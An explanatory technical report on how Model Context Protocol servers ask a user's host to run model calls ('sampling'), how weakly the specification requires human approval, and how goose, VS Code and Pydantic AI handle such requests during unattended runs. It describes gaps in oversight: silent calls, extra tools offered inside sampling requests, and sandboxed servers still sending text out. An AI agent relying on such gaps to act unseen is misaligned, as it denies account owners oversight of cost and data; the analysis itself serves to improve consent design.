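# Server-requested model calls in unattended AI agent workflows: visibility, consent and accountability

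## How a server comes to use the user's model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs that supply data or carry out actions. It lets a code editor's language model search an error tracker or read a database without the editor's makers having to write special code for either. In most exchanges, the application sends a request and the outside program answers. With a feature called sampling, the outside program can instead send the application a prompt. The application runs the user's language model on the prompt and returns the resulting text.

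When someone is at the keyboard, the application can show them the prompt and wait for a decision. But many agent workflows run on a timer or start in response to an event, with nobody there to see the prompt. The user's model may then do work for an outside program, on the user's account, without anyone knowing until later, if ever.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three roles. The host is the AI application the user runs, such as a code editor or an agent program. A server is an outside program that offers tools or data to the host. A client is a component inside the host that holds the connection to one server. The MCP project gives the example of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The editor creates one client when it connects to the server for Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when it connects to a second server for the local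 file system. People often call the whole host program the "client", which causes confusion only when one host has several servers.

Despite the name, a server may run on the user's own machine, as the file system server does. The Sentry server, by contrast, runs on Sentry's platform and typically serves many clients. When a remote server like this sends a sampling request, anything the user's model writes in response goes to a computer that someone else operates.

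When a client connects to a server, the two exchange lists of the features they support. The client sends the message `tools/list`, and the server replies with the name, description and expected input of each tool. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives the result to the model. The Model Context Protocol (2024) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them itself based on what the user typed. In an ordinary request, such as a question about the weather in San Francisco, the model picks a weather tool from the list and produces a structured call. The host intercepts the call, and the client sends it to the right server as a `tools/call` message. The server runs its code, and the host adds the result to the conversation, where the model uses it to write a reply.

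### The reverse direction

Some tools need a language model partway through their work. Jones's *MCP Sampling* (2025), written for the open-source agent program goose, sets out the options for a server's developer. The developer can write fixed rules, but these fail on loose text. The developer can have the server call a model provider directly, but must then manage API keys (the credentials that providers bill against), track costs and tie every user to one choice of model. Or the developer can use sampling, which lets the server use the model that the user has already connected. In Jones's example, a tool reads a file, sends its text back through the client with an instruction to summarise it in three bullet points, and returns the answer. The user sees a tool for summarising documents, while the model call is a detail of the server's code. FastMCP's *Sampling*, part of the manual for a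 Python library for writing MCP servers, shows that this call takes a single line of code, which sends the tool's prompt and waits for the response.

A server sends its prompt in a `sampling/createMessage` message. Under the first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024), the server may send this message during another operation, so that the model call is "nested" inside, for example, an unfinished tool call. The message contains the text for the model, a limit on the length of the answer and, optionally, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads first). It can also include model preferences, given as name hints and as weights between 0 and 1 for low cost, speed and capability. The client makes the final choice, and if it lacks access to the suggested model, it may use a comparable one from another company. The client then returns the generated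 text, the name of the model that wrote it and the reason it stopped.

The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a server's request to use the model. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) marked the feature as deprecated in July 2026. Since then, servers have sent the request inside a provisional result of the tool call, and clients have repeated the call with the answer attached.

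Sampling was meant to benefit both the server, which needs no API key, and the client, which keeps control over which model runs and on what terms. Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt (2025), in *The Complete MCP Experience*, announced support for sampling in Visual Studio Code in similar terms, saying that servers could use the customer's existing model subscription while the customer kept control over security, privacy and costs. However, whoever supplies the model also pays for the server's use of it. Chafik (2025), in *Sampling With Tools*, a proposal since adopted into the protocol, describes servers that run their own agent loops "using the client's tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers meter use).

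The value of the host's control over sampling requests depends on whether the host uses it. The Model Context Protocol (2024) architecture makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorisation decisions. A host that has no rule for sampling requests, or whose rule requires approval from someone who is absent, can inspect and refuse the requests but does neither. Even so, sampling gives the host more visibility than it has when a server calls a provider with its own key. Those calls bypass the host entirely, and FastMCP has a setting that makes a server always call a provider this way. A sampling request must pass through the host, which can at least keep a copy.

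Sampling can improve the answer a user gets. goose's *MCP Sampling Extensions*, a guide from when goose supported the feature, compares how the question "What's wrong with my database performance?" is handled with and without it. Without sampling, the database tool returns raw query times and table sizes, and goose's model offers the general advice that more indexes might help. With sampling, the tool first sends the model the same figures along with information about how the tables join, and the reply to the user identifies a missing index on one column and gives the command to create it. In both versions the user asks one question and goose makes one tool call. The example is constructed, so it shows the mechanism but doesn't measure the benefit.

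The protocol does not limit how many model calls a tool call may contain. Council of Mine, a demonstration server that Jones describes, stages a debate among nine invented characters and makes 19 sampling calls per debate: nine for opinions, nine for votes and one for a summary. Goose's *Council of Mine Extension (Retired)* records that current releases no longer handle sampling requests, so the example is now historical. Chafik's proposal made the number of calls open-ended by letting a server give the sampled model tools. The model requests a tool, the server runs it, and the server sends a new sampling request with the result added, as many times as the task needs. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2025), the revision that adopted the proposal, recommends but does not require a cap on such loops.

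### A nightly audit of 20 repositories

In *Beyond Single-User Bots*, Jain describes a use of goose that suits this kind of server well. A developer who must audit more than 20 codebases packages the checklist once, as a reusable "recipe", and can schedule it to run, say, on Thursdays so that Friday's releases don't break anything. Jain's account doesn't involve sampling. The version here adds it, and the details are invented.

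A company's host program starts at two every morning and audits 20 code repositories. It connects to an audit server that offers one tool, `audit_repository`. The host's model calls the tool once for each repository, and inside each tool call the server makes three sampling calls. That is 60 model calls a night at the server's request, on top of those the host makes to steer the run. For a repository named `billing`, in the message order that held before July 2026, client and server exchange eight messages:

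1. Client to server: `tools/call`, with the tool name `audit_repository` and the argument `billing`. The server reads the repository and finds the code that has changed since the last audit.
2. Server to client: `sampling/createMessage`, with the changed code and an instruction to summarise it.
3. Client to server: the model's summary.
4. Server to client: a second `sampling/createMessage`, with the summary, a list of the outside software packages that `billing` relies on, and an instruction to pick out likely security problems.
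5. Client to server: the model's list of problems.
6. Server to client: a third `sampling/createMessage`, with that list and an instruction to grade the repository and explain the grade in two sentences.
7. Client to server: the grade and the explanation.
8. Server to client: the result of the tool call that message 1 opened, "billing: grade B, two warnings".

The host then adds message 8 to its conversation, and its model goes on to the next repository.

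Messages 1 and 8 correspond to entries in the conversation that the host's model works from, but messages 2 to 7 need not appear there. The Model Context Protocol (2025) guide to client features counts this as an advantage, because making each sampling request a separate model call keeps the contexts apart and saves room in the main one. It also means that the agent running the audit has no trace of the 60 calls in its own context unless the host adds one. Without that record, if a developer asked the agent the next morning what it had done overnight, it would report only the 20 tool calls.

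The length limit caps only part of the account owner's cost. If every sampling request in the audit sets the limit at 1,000 tokens, the night's answers cannot exceed 60,000 tokens in total. The limit doesn't apply to prompts, and a prompt containing a large code change may be many times longer than its answer.

### What a person may fail to see

The developer who reads the audit report in the morning may not know that the sampling calls happened. The report has 20 lines, one per tool call, and a line like "grade B, two warnings" doesn't show whether a model or a fixed rule produced it. A higher usage total on the account is only weak evidence of sampling, since the total also includes the host's own calls.

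A developer may also know, perhaps from the server's manual, that the calls happen but not what they contain. The server composes the prompt, which can mix the server's data with the user's. In the Model Context Protocol project's own example, a travel server sends the model 47 flight options along with the traveller's preference for a morning departure and at most one layover. In the audit, message 2 contains the company's source code. The server's copy of a prompt may also differ from what the model receives, because the client can alter or drop the requested system prompt without notifying the server.

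The host also cannot see how the server uses the model's answers. The audit server receives three pieces of text about `billing` and returns one line, which it may have built from all three or from the last alone. It may also have stored the summary of the code or passed it to another company. A host that kept messages 2 to 7 could prove that the calls took place, reproduce their text, and compare the answers with the returned line. It could not trace the text further, because the server's operator holds the evidence of what happened next.

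### Permission, notice and consent

An unattended run is an agent workflow that starts or continues with no person present to answer a prompt. Such runs are now an ordinary commercial product. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers scheduled tasks that run hourly, nightly or when something happens in a repository, and that keep running while the owner's laptop is closed. Their usage counts against the owner's account, and anything they do through the owner's connected services appears under the owner's name.

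A silent call is a model call, harmless or not, made at a server's request without any responsible person being told at the time. All 60 calls in the audit are silent if the host lets them through at two in the morning without notifying anyone on duty. They still count as silent if the developer reads about them in a log at nine.

Approval is a person's decision to allow or refuse one model call or its result. Somebody who reads message 4 and clicks "allow" has approved one call out of 60. A standing permission is a decision made in advance that covers a defined class of calls, for example that the audit server may make up to three calls per repository with a given model. An unattended run must either rely on standing permissions or stop and wait for someone. A call covered by a standing permission can still be silent, because the person who granted the permission may not learn that the call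 was made.

Notice means telling a person that a call will happen, is happening or has happened. The person may have no power to object, as with a morning e-mail about the night's calls. Consent is agreement by someone who is entitled to give it, knows what it covers and can refuse. Clicking to approve a call is a poor example of consent if the box hides the prompt, or if the developer who clicks has no authority to send the company's code to an outside firm.

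Scheduling the audit should not be treated as consent to everything the audit involves. Under Anthropic's documentation for its own product, a scheduled task's stored instruction counts as the assignment for the run but not as approval or consent for actions during it, because the trigger shows only that an authorised session on the account saved the text earlier. Although this rule covers only one company's product, the same reasoning applies to the audit, because the developer who wrote "audit these 20 repositories every night" had not seen message 4 and may not have known that the server would send anything like it.

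Most server-requested calls are benign, judging by the uses that server authors describe. Jones recommends sampling for summaries, translations, classifying text and extracting facts from untidy documents, which is the sort of work the audit server does. The 19 calls of a Council of Mine debate follow from a design that Jones published, code included. Calls can also be silent without the server hiding anything. If the developer starts the audit at two in the afternoon, in a host that displays each request, 60 prompts appear on the screen. At two in the morning, in a host that lets them through, the server sends the same 60 prompts and nobody sees them. The difference lies in the host's settings and in who is at the desk, so a silent call does not prove abuse by the server, though an abusive call would be just as silent in that setup.

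## What the MCP specification says about human approval

Every sampling request passes through the host, so the protocol's rule on approval applies to hosts. The sampling page of the Model Context Protocol specification, published in November 2024, states in a highlighted warning that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" with the "ability to deny" a server's requests. It also recommends that applications make requests easy to review, let users view and edit a prompt before it goes to the model, and show users the model's answer before it goes to the server.

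Developers can build any interface they like because, according to the passage just above the warning, the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". This is compatible with the warning, which is about whether a person can refuse rather than how the host asks. A pop-up window or a message to a phone would satisfy both statements.

It is less clear how much the first statement requires. On the more natural reading, a person should see each request and each answer, so an unattended run at two in the morning departs from the recommendation. On a looser reading, the developer in the nightly audit had the "ability to deny" all 60 requests because they could have switched sampling off before going home. The further recommendations count against the looser reading, since they include letting users edit prompts, and nobody can edit a prompt that the server has not yet written.

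### SHOULD and MUST

The capitalized key words in the MCP specification have the meanings defined in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), a short memo that grades the requirements in internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that an implementer may have valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but has to understand and carefully weigh the full implications first. MAY marks an item as optional.

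A host that approves every sampling request automatically can therefore still conform to MCP, if the company that writes it had a good reason and thought it through. That company judges its own reasons, and MCP does not require it to record them or tell users about them. Two hosts could treat the audit server's requests in opposite ways and both conform, and real clients do vary in how they apply the rule.

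Bradner also asks standards writers to explain the security implications of ignoring a recommendation, because most implementers lack the experience that went into the specification and the effects "may be very subtle". The warning on the sampling page gives its reason as "trust & safety and security" but does not describe an attack or a loss that approval would prevent, so it is little help to host developers who want to weigh the implications of ignoring it.

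### A stricter sentence on the front page

The front page of the first revision, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024), has a stronger sentence: "Users must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests." It adds that users should control whether sampling occurs at all, what prompt the model receives and what results the server can see. The sentence about explicit approval is the strictest on the subject, but it is not a requirement in the standard's own terms, because its "must" is in lower case and the page's conventions give key words their special meaning "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". The page also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and then says that implementers SHOULD build robust consent flows. Read alone, the sentence would forbid automatic approval, and anyone who read only the front page could reasonably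 think it was a requirement.

Model Context Protocol's official guide to client features is less strict about human approval. It describes human control of sampling as "not a requirement" and lists automatic approval "for trusted operations" among the settings a user might choose. It then concludes that the design "ensures" that server-requested calls cannot reach sensitive data without explicit user consent. That doesn't follow if human control is optional. A user who turns on automatic approval for one server has arguably consented to a class of calls, but the host's maker could also turn it on by default, and then nobody would have consented.

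The approval rule on the sampling page is worded identically in the November 2024, June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026 revisions of the MCP specification, although sampling itself changed considerably. By June 2025, requests could include audio as well as text and images, and the November 2025 revision added tools. The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling and changed how requests are sent, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the approval rule.

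The front page has changed more. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the November revision, still had the lower-case "must". A June 2026 draft of the front page, on the Model Context Protocol site, omits that stricter sentence along with the other sampling principles. It keeps only the general principles, such as the one that users must consent to all data access and operations. The SHOULD remains on the sampling page, which still applies to hosts that support sampling.

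### Two reviews for each model call

In the message diagram on the sampling page, the user reviews messages at two points. The client first shows the user the server's request, and sends the prompt to the model after the user has approved or changed it. The client then shows the user the model's answer, and passes it to the server only after the user has approved or changed it.

In the first review, a person decides whether the account owner pays for the call and what text the model provider receives. In the audit, the server reads the `billing` code before it writes message 2, so refusing the call would keep the code only from the model provider.

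In the second review, the user checks the model's response to "decide whether to allow the server to see it", according to a comment in Model Context Protocol's *CreateSamplingMessageResult*, a page of the manual for the official PHP library. This review matters most when the host has added its own material. A server can use the `includeContext` field to ask the client to add context from every server connected to the host, so an answer about `billing` might draw on the company's error tracker. The client may ignore the field, and the July 2026 revision deprecates the all-servers setting. If a client does add this context, the second review is the last chance for a person to stop error-tracker data from reaching the audit server.

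The diagram doesn't show what happens when nobody is there to review a request, and the specification has no rule on whether the host should then wait, refuse or go ahead. If a user is present and refuses, the client was supposed to return an error reading "User rejected sampling request" until July 2026, and since then it can just not repeat the tool call. The closest guidance on absence is in an amendment on a different subject, Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*. Implementers must set time limits long enough for human delays, which "may be unbounded", and the amendment warns that network equipment may cut the connection before the user responds. A request that reaches the host at 2 a.m. might wait seven hours for a developer who arrives at nine, if the connection lasts that long.

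### What the server gets back

The result of a sampling request has four main fields: `role`, `content`, `model` and `stopReason`. In the Model Context Protocol's example, a server requests the capital of France and receives the role "assistant", the text "The capital of France is Paris.", the name of a Claude model and the stop reason `endTurn`, which means the model had finished its answer.

None of these fields records whether a person saw the prompt or the answer. In the audit, message 3 would look the same whether the developer had studied the summary for five minutes or the host had forwarded it immediately. If the developer deleted a sentence from the summary before approving it, the `model` field would still name the model as the source of the text. Timing might give the server some evidence, since an answer that arrives within two seconds leaves little time for reading, but a longer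 delay could come from a careful reader or a busy model.

MCP servers can also make elicitation requests, which ask the user for information through the host, such as a GitHub username. The Model Context Protocol schema, which defines the format of each message, requires the result to include an `action` field with the value accept, decline or cancel. This field reports the user's decision, but sampling doesn't use it. A client could add its own note to a sampling result, since the format permits extra fields, but the server couldn't check whether the note was true.

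One reasonable argument for leaving out such a field is that a result marked "no person reviewed this" would show the operator of a dishonest server which hosts were running unattended, and the operator could save abusive prompts for those. But without the field, honest servers lack the information too. The audit server cannot hold back a grade until someone has read the model's reasons for it. Only the host can keep evidence that the customer's staff approved anything, so the audit server's operator cannot later show this from the server's own messages.

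### Tools inside a sampling request

Chafik's proposal (SEP-1577) made approval harder. Before it became part of the protocol in November 2025, a server that wanted the sampled model to use tools had to describe them in the prompt and extract the model's tool requests from free text. Under the proposal, a sampling request can include a list of tool definitions and a setting for whether the model may, must or must not use them. The specification does use MUST for these requests. A client that supports them must declare that support, and servers must not send them to a client that hasn't. A host's developers can therefore keep tools out of sampling by not declaring support.

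Under the July 2026 text, the tools can be ones the host doesn't already know about, since their definitions apply only to the one sampling request and "don't need to correspond to registered tools". A careful developer might read the description of the audit server's one listed tool and allow it. The server could then send a sampling request that offers the model two more tools, say `search_code` and `look_up_advisory`, that weren't on any list the developer saw. The server runs these tools itself, so they don't by themselves give it access to the developer's machine, but they do let the model choose what to send to the server, using whatever is in the prompt. To learn about these tools, the developer would have to read the sampling request.

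In his summary of the proposal, Chafik describes the resulting loops as "still under the user supervision". The specification's diagram shows what that supervision involves, using a question about the weather in Paris and London:

1. The user approves the server's first request, and the client sends it to the model.
2. The model asks for two weather lookups, and the user approves them together. The server runs both.
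3. The server sends a second request with the results added, and the user approves that.
4. The model writes its answer, and the user approves it before the server sees it.

Chafik also considered letting the client run other servers' tools during such a loop but left the idea for later. He worried that a user might approve a Gmail tool by mistake and give the server access to private emails.

### Counting the reviews

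In one round of tool use, the model asks for tools, the server runs them, and the results go back to the model. If a task takes *k* rounds, the client calls the model *k* + 1 times, once at the start of each round and once more for the final answer. Reviews before and after every call bring the total to 2(*k* + 1) reviews. The weather question has one round, so it needs two model calls and four reviews, as in the diagram. Asking about a third city in the same round would not change these counts.

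Suppose the audit server now uses tools. The model's first response calls a tool to get the changed code in a repository, its second calls a tool to get known flaws in the software packages, and its third gives the grade. Here *k* = 2, so each repository needs three model calls and six reviews. For 20 repositories, that is 60 calls, the same as in the version without tools, and 120 reviews. The table assumes each review takes 30 seconds.

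| Rounds per repository | Model calls per night | Reviews per night | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 1 hour |
| 5 | 120 | 240 | 2 hours |
| 10 | 220 | 440 | 3 hours 40 minutes |

Thirty seconds is probably too low for this material. An answer at the 1,000-token limit is roughly 750 English words, or about three minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. If all 60 answers reached the limit, reading them would take three hours, not counting the 60 prompts. The prompts also grow, because each follow-up request repeats the earlier exchange and adds the new tool results, though a host could display only the new part. A developer who spent five seconds on each prompt and each answer would finish in ten minutes having read almost nothing, and a long series of approval boxes makes this more likely.

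The developer also couldn't save up the reviews and do them in one sitting. The second request for `billing` depends on the approved answer to the first, so the approval boxes appear one at a time, with pauses while the model and the server work. If the host audits the repositories one after another, somebody has to be there for the whole run. Auditing all 20 at once would shorten the waiting, but the developer would still have just as much to read. Either way, the audit is no longer unattended if the recommendation is followed in full.

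### Whether approval should be a MUST

The review count is a good argument for keeping the rule a SHOULD. If every request needed a person's approval, a harmless nightly audit would breach the standard unless someone stayed up to approve its requests. A company that trusts the server, caps the number of calls and reads the morning report has the kind of valid reason for an exception that Bradner's definition allows. A strict rule would also be easy to get around, since the server could call a model provider directly instead of going through the host. In explaining why few clients adopted sampling, Model Context Protocol already lists human approval among the things that made the feature complex to implement.

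Human approval is also hard to enforce, because MCP defines messages, and no message shows what was on the user's screen. The Model Context Protocol guide gives a similar reason for the weak rule on roots, which a client uses to tell a server which folders to work in. The specification says servers SHOULD, rather than MUST, respect those boundaries because servers run code that the client cannot control. With sampling, the server cannot control what the client displays. Bradner also warns against using MUST to impose a method that two programs don't need in order to work together.

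However, the same passage in Bradner allows MUST for limiting behaviour that could cause harm, and MCP justifies its approval rule on grounds of safety and security. MCP also uses MUST for another rule that is hard to enforce. The sampling page requires that both parties "MUST handle sensitive data appropriately", which is at least as hard to verify from messages as approval would be.

The amendment on server requests offers a closer precedent. It changed a SHOULD to a MUST, so that servers may send sampling requests only as part of an operation the client began, although it acknowledged that the protocol's data layer did not enforce this. But the amendment required few changes to existing software, since a scan of GitHub found only one program that broke the new rule, and it belonged to the amendment's author. A client can also recognise an offending request, because it arrives when no operation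 is open. A MUST on approval would probably put many more programs in breach, and the server would have no comparable way to detect a violation.

One of the amendment's reasons applies poorly to unattended runs. The amendment is meant to help users understand that sampling happens "because they initiated an action, not spontaneously". That is true when the developer starts the audit by hand, but when a timer starts it at two in the morning, the only link to a person may be a schedule that someone saved weeks earlier.

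These arguments for a SHOULD work well against a requirement to approve every call, but they are much weaker against a narrower requirement, for example that a host MUST NOT answer a server's sampling requests until a user has switched sampling on for that server, or that it MUST tell the user when it approves requests automatically. The nightly audit could run under either rule without 120 reviews, and the host's makers could still design the interface as they liked. A tester could check compliance by installing the host, connecting a server that sends a sampling request, and watching what happens. The front page came close to the first rule with its principle that users should control "whether sampling occurs at all", but the "should" was in lower case, and the sampling page never made the principle a requirement.

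## How goose, VS Code and Pydantic AI answer sampling requests

Since the specification only recommends human approval, a host's makers decide whether anyone sees a sampling request. The agent program goose let every connected server use the user's model without asking the user. Visual Studio Code (VS Code) has the user approve each server. Pydantic AI, a Python library for building agents, answers sampling requests only after the agent's developer names a model for them, and then answers them without asking anyone. The audit server would request the same three answers per repository from each program, but the company could pay for 60 model calls a night or for none.

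### Automatic sampling in goose

In goose, MCP servers are called "extensions". When goose supported sampling, the feature was "automatically enabled", according to goose's guide, and any extension that used it got the same model as goose. The guide doesn't describe an approval step or a way to turn sampling off. Extension developers could therefore count on sampling working for every goose user, but any extension a user installed could increase that user's model bill.

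goose's other defaults are also permissive. Its *Using Extensions* guide warns that goose "operates autonomously by default" and can use its built-in developer tools to run commands and change files without approval. Users can choose stricter permission modes. One requires approval for every tool use, another requires it only for riskier actions, and a third allows chat but no extensions. In the first two modes, the approval prompts are about tools. A user in the stricter of these would have been asked about `audit_repository` and, by approving it, would have started server code that went on to make three model calls. The sampling guide doesn't mention permission modes.

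Users didn't always choose the extensions themselves, either. When a task needs a tool that goose lacks, goose can find and enable a suitable extension for the session. In one documented example, a user asks for all pending orders in a production database. The command-line version asks the user to approve a PostgreSQL extension, while the desktop version's transcript shows goose enabling it without asking. If an extension enabled this way used sampling, it would have had the same access to the model as one the user had picked. As safeguards, goose checks external extensions for known malware, and a company can give it a list of allowed extensions.

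### Scheduled recipes in goose

A user can schedule a recipe like Jain's with the "Create Schedule" button mentioned in goose's *Shareable Recipes*. The command reference on Mintlify also lists `goose schedule add`, which takes a name, a code for the recurring time and the recipe. A recipe must include an opening prompt to run without a user, according to goose's *Reusable Recipes*.

The manual for goose's headless mode, which runs without a user, has an example very close to the nightly audit, in which a timer starts a security audit at two every morning and goose emails the report to the security team. In this mode, goose cannot ask for approval, so an operation that needs it either follows the configured defaults or fails. The manual therefore recommends setting the permission mode to automatic. But sampling had no approval step, so the audit server would have got its 60 answers whether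 or not a user was present.

The headless manual also recommends capping the number of turns in a run, at 50 for example, to "prevent runaway execution". If goose makes one tool call per turn, the audit takes about 21 turns, 20 for the repositories and one to finish. The sampling calls happen inside the tool calls, so the cap probably didn't count them. If so, the server could have made 30 model calls per repository instead of three, a total of 600 a night, and stayed within the cap.

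The manual does describe a setting that turns off a much smaller background model call, which goose makes to name each session. It also describes an option not to save the session, which the 2 a.m. example uses. The manual recommends this option for one-off tasks and suggests keeping the session for longer workflows that may need debugging. A developer who copied the example for the nightly audit would have had no saved session to consult, even for the 20 tool calls.

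### Requests from an app's own page

Goose was still extending sampling in April 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Where New MCP Ideas Go to Become Real* (2026) reports on a talk by Alex Hancock, a core maintainer of goose, which the foundation now governs. Hancock demonstrated an experiment with MCP Apps, interactive pages that a server supplies and the host displays. The server normally sends the sampling request, but in the experiment the page sent it over a bridge to goose, which ran the model and returned the answer to the page. The report suggests that such apps could one day interpret images, audio or video inside the interface.

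This was not yet part of the MCP specification, but a draft on GitHub would have given such requests a standard form, including loops in which the model uses tools. Hancock offered to switch goose to that draft. A scheduled run has no screen to show an app on, so the experiment mattered mainly when a user was present. Even then, it would have made model calls less closely tied to the user's actions, because a page can stay open after the tool call that produced it has finished, and its code can send a request without a click from the user.

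Current releases of goose no longer handle sampling requests, so the audit server would have to call a model provider with its own key or return its results without a grade. Older releases have the automatic behaviour described above, so a company that uses goose needs to know which version its scheduled jobs run.

### Per-server approval in VS Code

VS Code has two harnesses, programs that run an agent's loop of model calls and tool calls, and they handle sampling requests differently. The older Local harness is due for removal in February 2027. Its replacement, the Copilot harness, uses the same software as GitHub's command-line agent and the GitHub Copilot app.

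In the Local harness, the user authorises a server to use models, according to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*. The user can also restrict the server to certain models, and VS Code then chooses among them, taking the server's preferences into account. This model picker dates from the June 2025 release that Kirschner and colleagues announced. A menu command opens a log of sampling requests.

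The authorisation is for access to models, not for a particular prompt. In the audit, the developer would approve the server before it had written most of its 60 prompts, and could look at the log the next morning. The developer could also use the model restriction to allow only a cheap model, which would keep down the price of each call but not the number of calls.

The Copilot harness supports sampling "during an active turn, with per-server approval". A turn is the agent's work on one message from the user. The harness picks the model and treats the server's preferences as hints. VS Code's guide warns that the Local harness's model restrictions and sampling log don't carry over, and it describes no replacement for either. A user who switches to the Copilot harness may therefore have less control over which models a server uses and less chance of finding out what the server sent them.

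Approving a server's use of models is a separate decision from trusting the server to start or letting the agent call its tools. This matters for developers who rely on a sandbox, which restricts the files and internet domains a server can reach. According to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the editor automatically approves a sandboxed server's tool calls because the server runs in a controlled environment. But a sampling request travels over the server's connection to the editor, so if the developer has also approved the server for sampling, it can presumably still send text to the model provider, even from a sandbox with no internet access.

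### Calls during a chat and outside one

A user might want to let a server use the model during a chat but not at other times. In the Local harness, the relevant setting is `chat.mcp.serverSampling`, which VS Code describes as choosing the models that servers may use for requests "in the background". The description doesn't mention separate permissions for calls during a chat and calls outside one.

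The Copilot harness ties sampling to an active turn. According to VS Code's guide, the harness declines elicitation requests when no turn is active, but the guide doesn't specify what happens to sampling requests in that case. The harness may well decline them too, but server developers would have to test that.

A turn can run for hours after the user has left, for example when a developer types one message at six in the evening and goes home. The harness has a mode for this, Autopilot, which lets the agent work without stopping for questions. Autopilot cancels elicitation requests, which need a person's answer, but allows sampling if the server has prior approval.

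Suppose the developer leaves the nightly audit running in Autopilot. If they approved the audit server beforehand, that approval covers all 60 requests, which fall within one turn, and the harness can answer them with nobody there. If they forgot, the server gets no answers. VS Code's guidance is that servers should handle refusals without blocking, so a well-written audit server would return 20 results without grades, and the developer would find out in the morning that the approval was missing. This failure is safer than goose's because the server can't use the model when the developer forgets a step.

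### The developer's decision in Pydantic AI

Pydantic AI has no user interface of its own. Developers use it to write agents, which might run as scripts on a timer or behind a company's website. The developer therefore decides in code how the agent handles sampling requests, before anyone uses it.

In version 1 of Pydantic AI, developers could set `allow_sampling` separately for each server. Pyrastra's *How to Use MCP Sampling and Elicitation in Pydantic AI*, an unofficial tutorial, shows how to set it to false, so that a developer can still use the server's tools but the server can't use the model. The tutorial presents this as a way to turn sampling off, which suggests that it was on by default.

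Pydantic's *Upgrade Guide* explains that version 2 replaced the old server classes with a single one, `MCPToolset`. Pydantic's reference manual lists every option of the new class, and `allow_sampling` is not among them. A server can sample only if the developer supplies either a `sampling_model` or a `sampling_handler`, which is the developer's own function for answering the requests. Both are empty by default, so a developer who has never heard of sampling doesn't permit it by accident.

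A developer can set the model for a single server, or call `agent.set_mcp_sampling_model()` to set one for every MCP server registered with the agent. By default, this call gives the servers the agent's own model. A developer who adds it for the audit server also gives the model to the company's error tracker, if the agent is connected to that. Pyrastra suggests naming a cheaper model in the call, since servers often request only simple classification or formatting.

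Pydantic's *Client* includes a complete example in which a server's tool draws pictures by having the client's model write them as SVG, a text format for images. When a user asks for a robot in a punk style, the server sends a sampling request, and the user gets the name of the finished file. The developer permits the model call with one line of code, and the program never asks the user about it.

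If the company put such an agent on its website, its customers would be in the same position. A prompt from a server could contain a customer's text, and the customer would see only the final answer. The developer could build an approval screen and connect it through `sampling_handler`, but Pydantic AI doesn't supply or require one. The Rust library documented in Docs.rs' *turbomcp-client 3.1.5* at least includes a code comment telling whoever writes the handler to show the user the request and then the result, but the comment doesn't enforce either step.

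### What the library controls

When Pydantic AI answers a server's sampling request with a `sampling_model`, it applies the request's length limit, temperature (a setting for how much the answers vary) and stop markers, according to Pydantic. So the server operator chooses the nightly audit's limit of 1,000 tokens per answer. If the operator raised it to 8,000 in an update, the maximum for the night's answers would rise from 60,000 tokens to 480,000 with no change to the company's code. A developer who wants a firm limit has to write a handler, which could also refuse a fourth call for the same repository or save each prompt to a file.

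Pydantic AI is stricter about a server's general instructions than about sampling prompts. An MCP server can send instructions for using the server, but `MCPToolset` leaves them out unless the developer asks for them. Pydantic's reason is that the model would give them the same authority as the developer's own instructions. A sampling prompt goes to the model in a separate call, so it cannot take over the main agent as directly, which may explain the difference. It can still cost money, and the model's answer can reach the main agent as part of a tool's result.

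Pydantic AI can also assign a sampling request to the wrong run when several runs share one connection to a server on the same machine. This type of connection doesn't identify which tool call a request came from, so Pydantic AI assigns the request to the run that opened the connection, or to no run if the connection was opened outside one. If the developer audits several repositories at once over a shared connection, a summary of the code in `billing` could appear under another repository's run. The library prints a warning the first time requests overlap, and its manual recommends a separate connection for each run.

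Current versions of Pydantic AI don't support the audit's original message order by default. Pydantic AI connects to servers through FastMCP, and version 4 of FastMCP rejects a sampling request sent in the middle of a tool call, as the July 2026 protocol requires. The developer can restore the old order with a legacy setting. If the server uses the new order, Pydantic AI answers with the same `sampling_model` and repeats the tool call.

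Developers can also use Pydantic AI inside a server. In an example from Pydantic's *Server*, a poetry tool contains an agent that sends its model calls back through the client. When the client's user asks for one poem, the number of model calls depends on that agent, whose instructions the server's developer wrote.

### The three programs compared

The table summarises what each program's documentation describes. "Not stated" means that the official guides to the feature leave the point open.

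| | goose, releases with sampling | VS Code, Local harness | VS Code, Copilot harness | Pydantic AI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Yes | No, the user must authorise the server | No, the server needs approval | No, the developer must supply a model or handler |
| Who is asked? | Nobody | The user | The user | Nobody; the developer decides in code |
| How often? | Never | Per server; how long it lasts is not stated | Per server; how long it lasts is not stated | Never, unless the developer adds a question |
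| What is shown? | Nothing described | A request for access to models, then a log | Not stated | Nothing, unless the developer adds a display |
| With nobody present? | Calls go ahead | Not stated | Autopilot needs prior approval | Calls go ahead if a model is set |
| What limits apply? | None described for sampling | The models the user allows | Active turns only | The server's own length limit, plus any the developer writes |

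None of the three describes a review of each prompt and each answer, as the specification recommends. In the nightly audit, goose would have needed only an installed extension to make 60 calls. VS Code and Pydantic AI can also make 60, but only after someone has approved the server or written a line of code. In all three cases, no one is notified of the calls unless the company adds some form of notice.

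VS Code and Pydantic AI differ most when the developer and the user are different people. If one engineer writes the audit script, runs it and is responsible for the bill, it matters little whether permission is given in a dialog or in the code. If the company sells the audit to other firms, a VS Code user at one of those firms would at least have had to approve the server, while a customer using an agent built with Pydantic AI may not know the server exists.

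### Other clients and the ones without sampling

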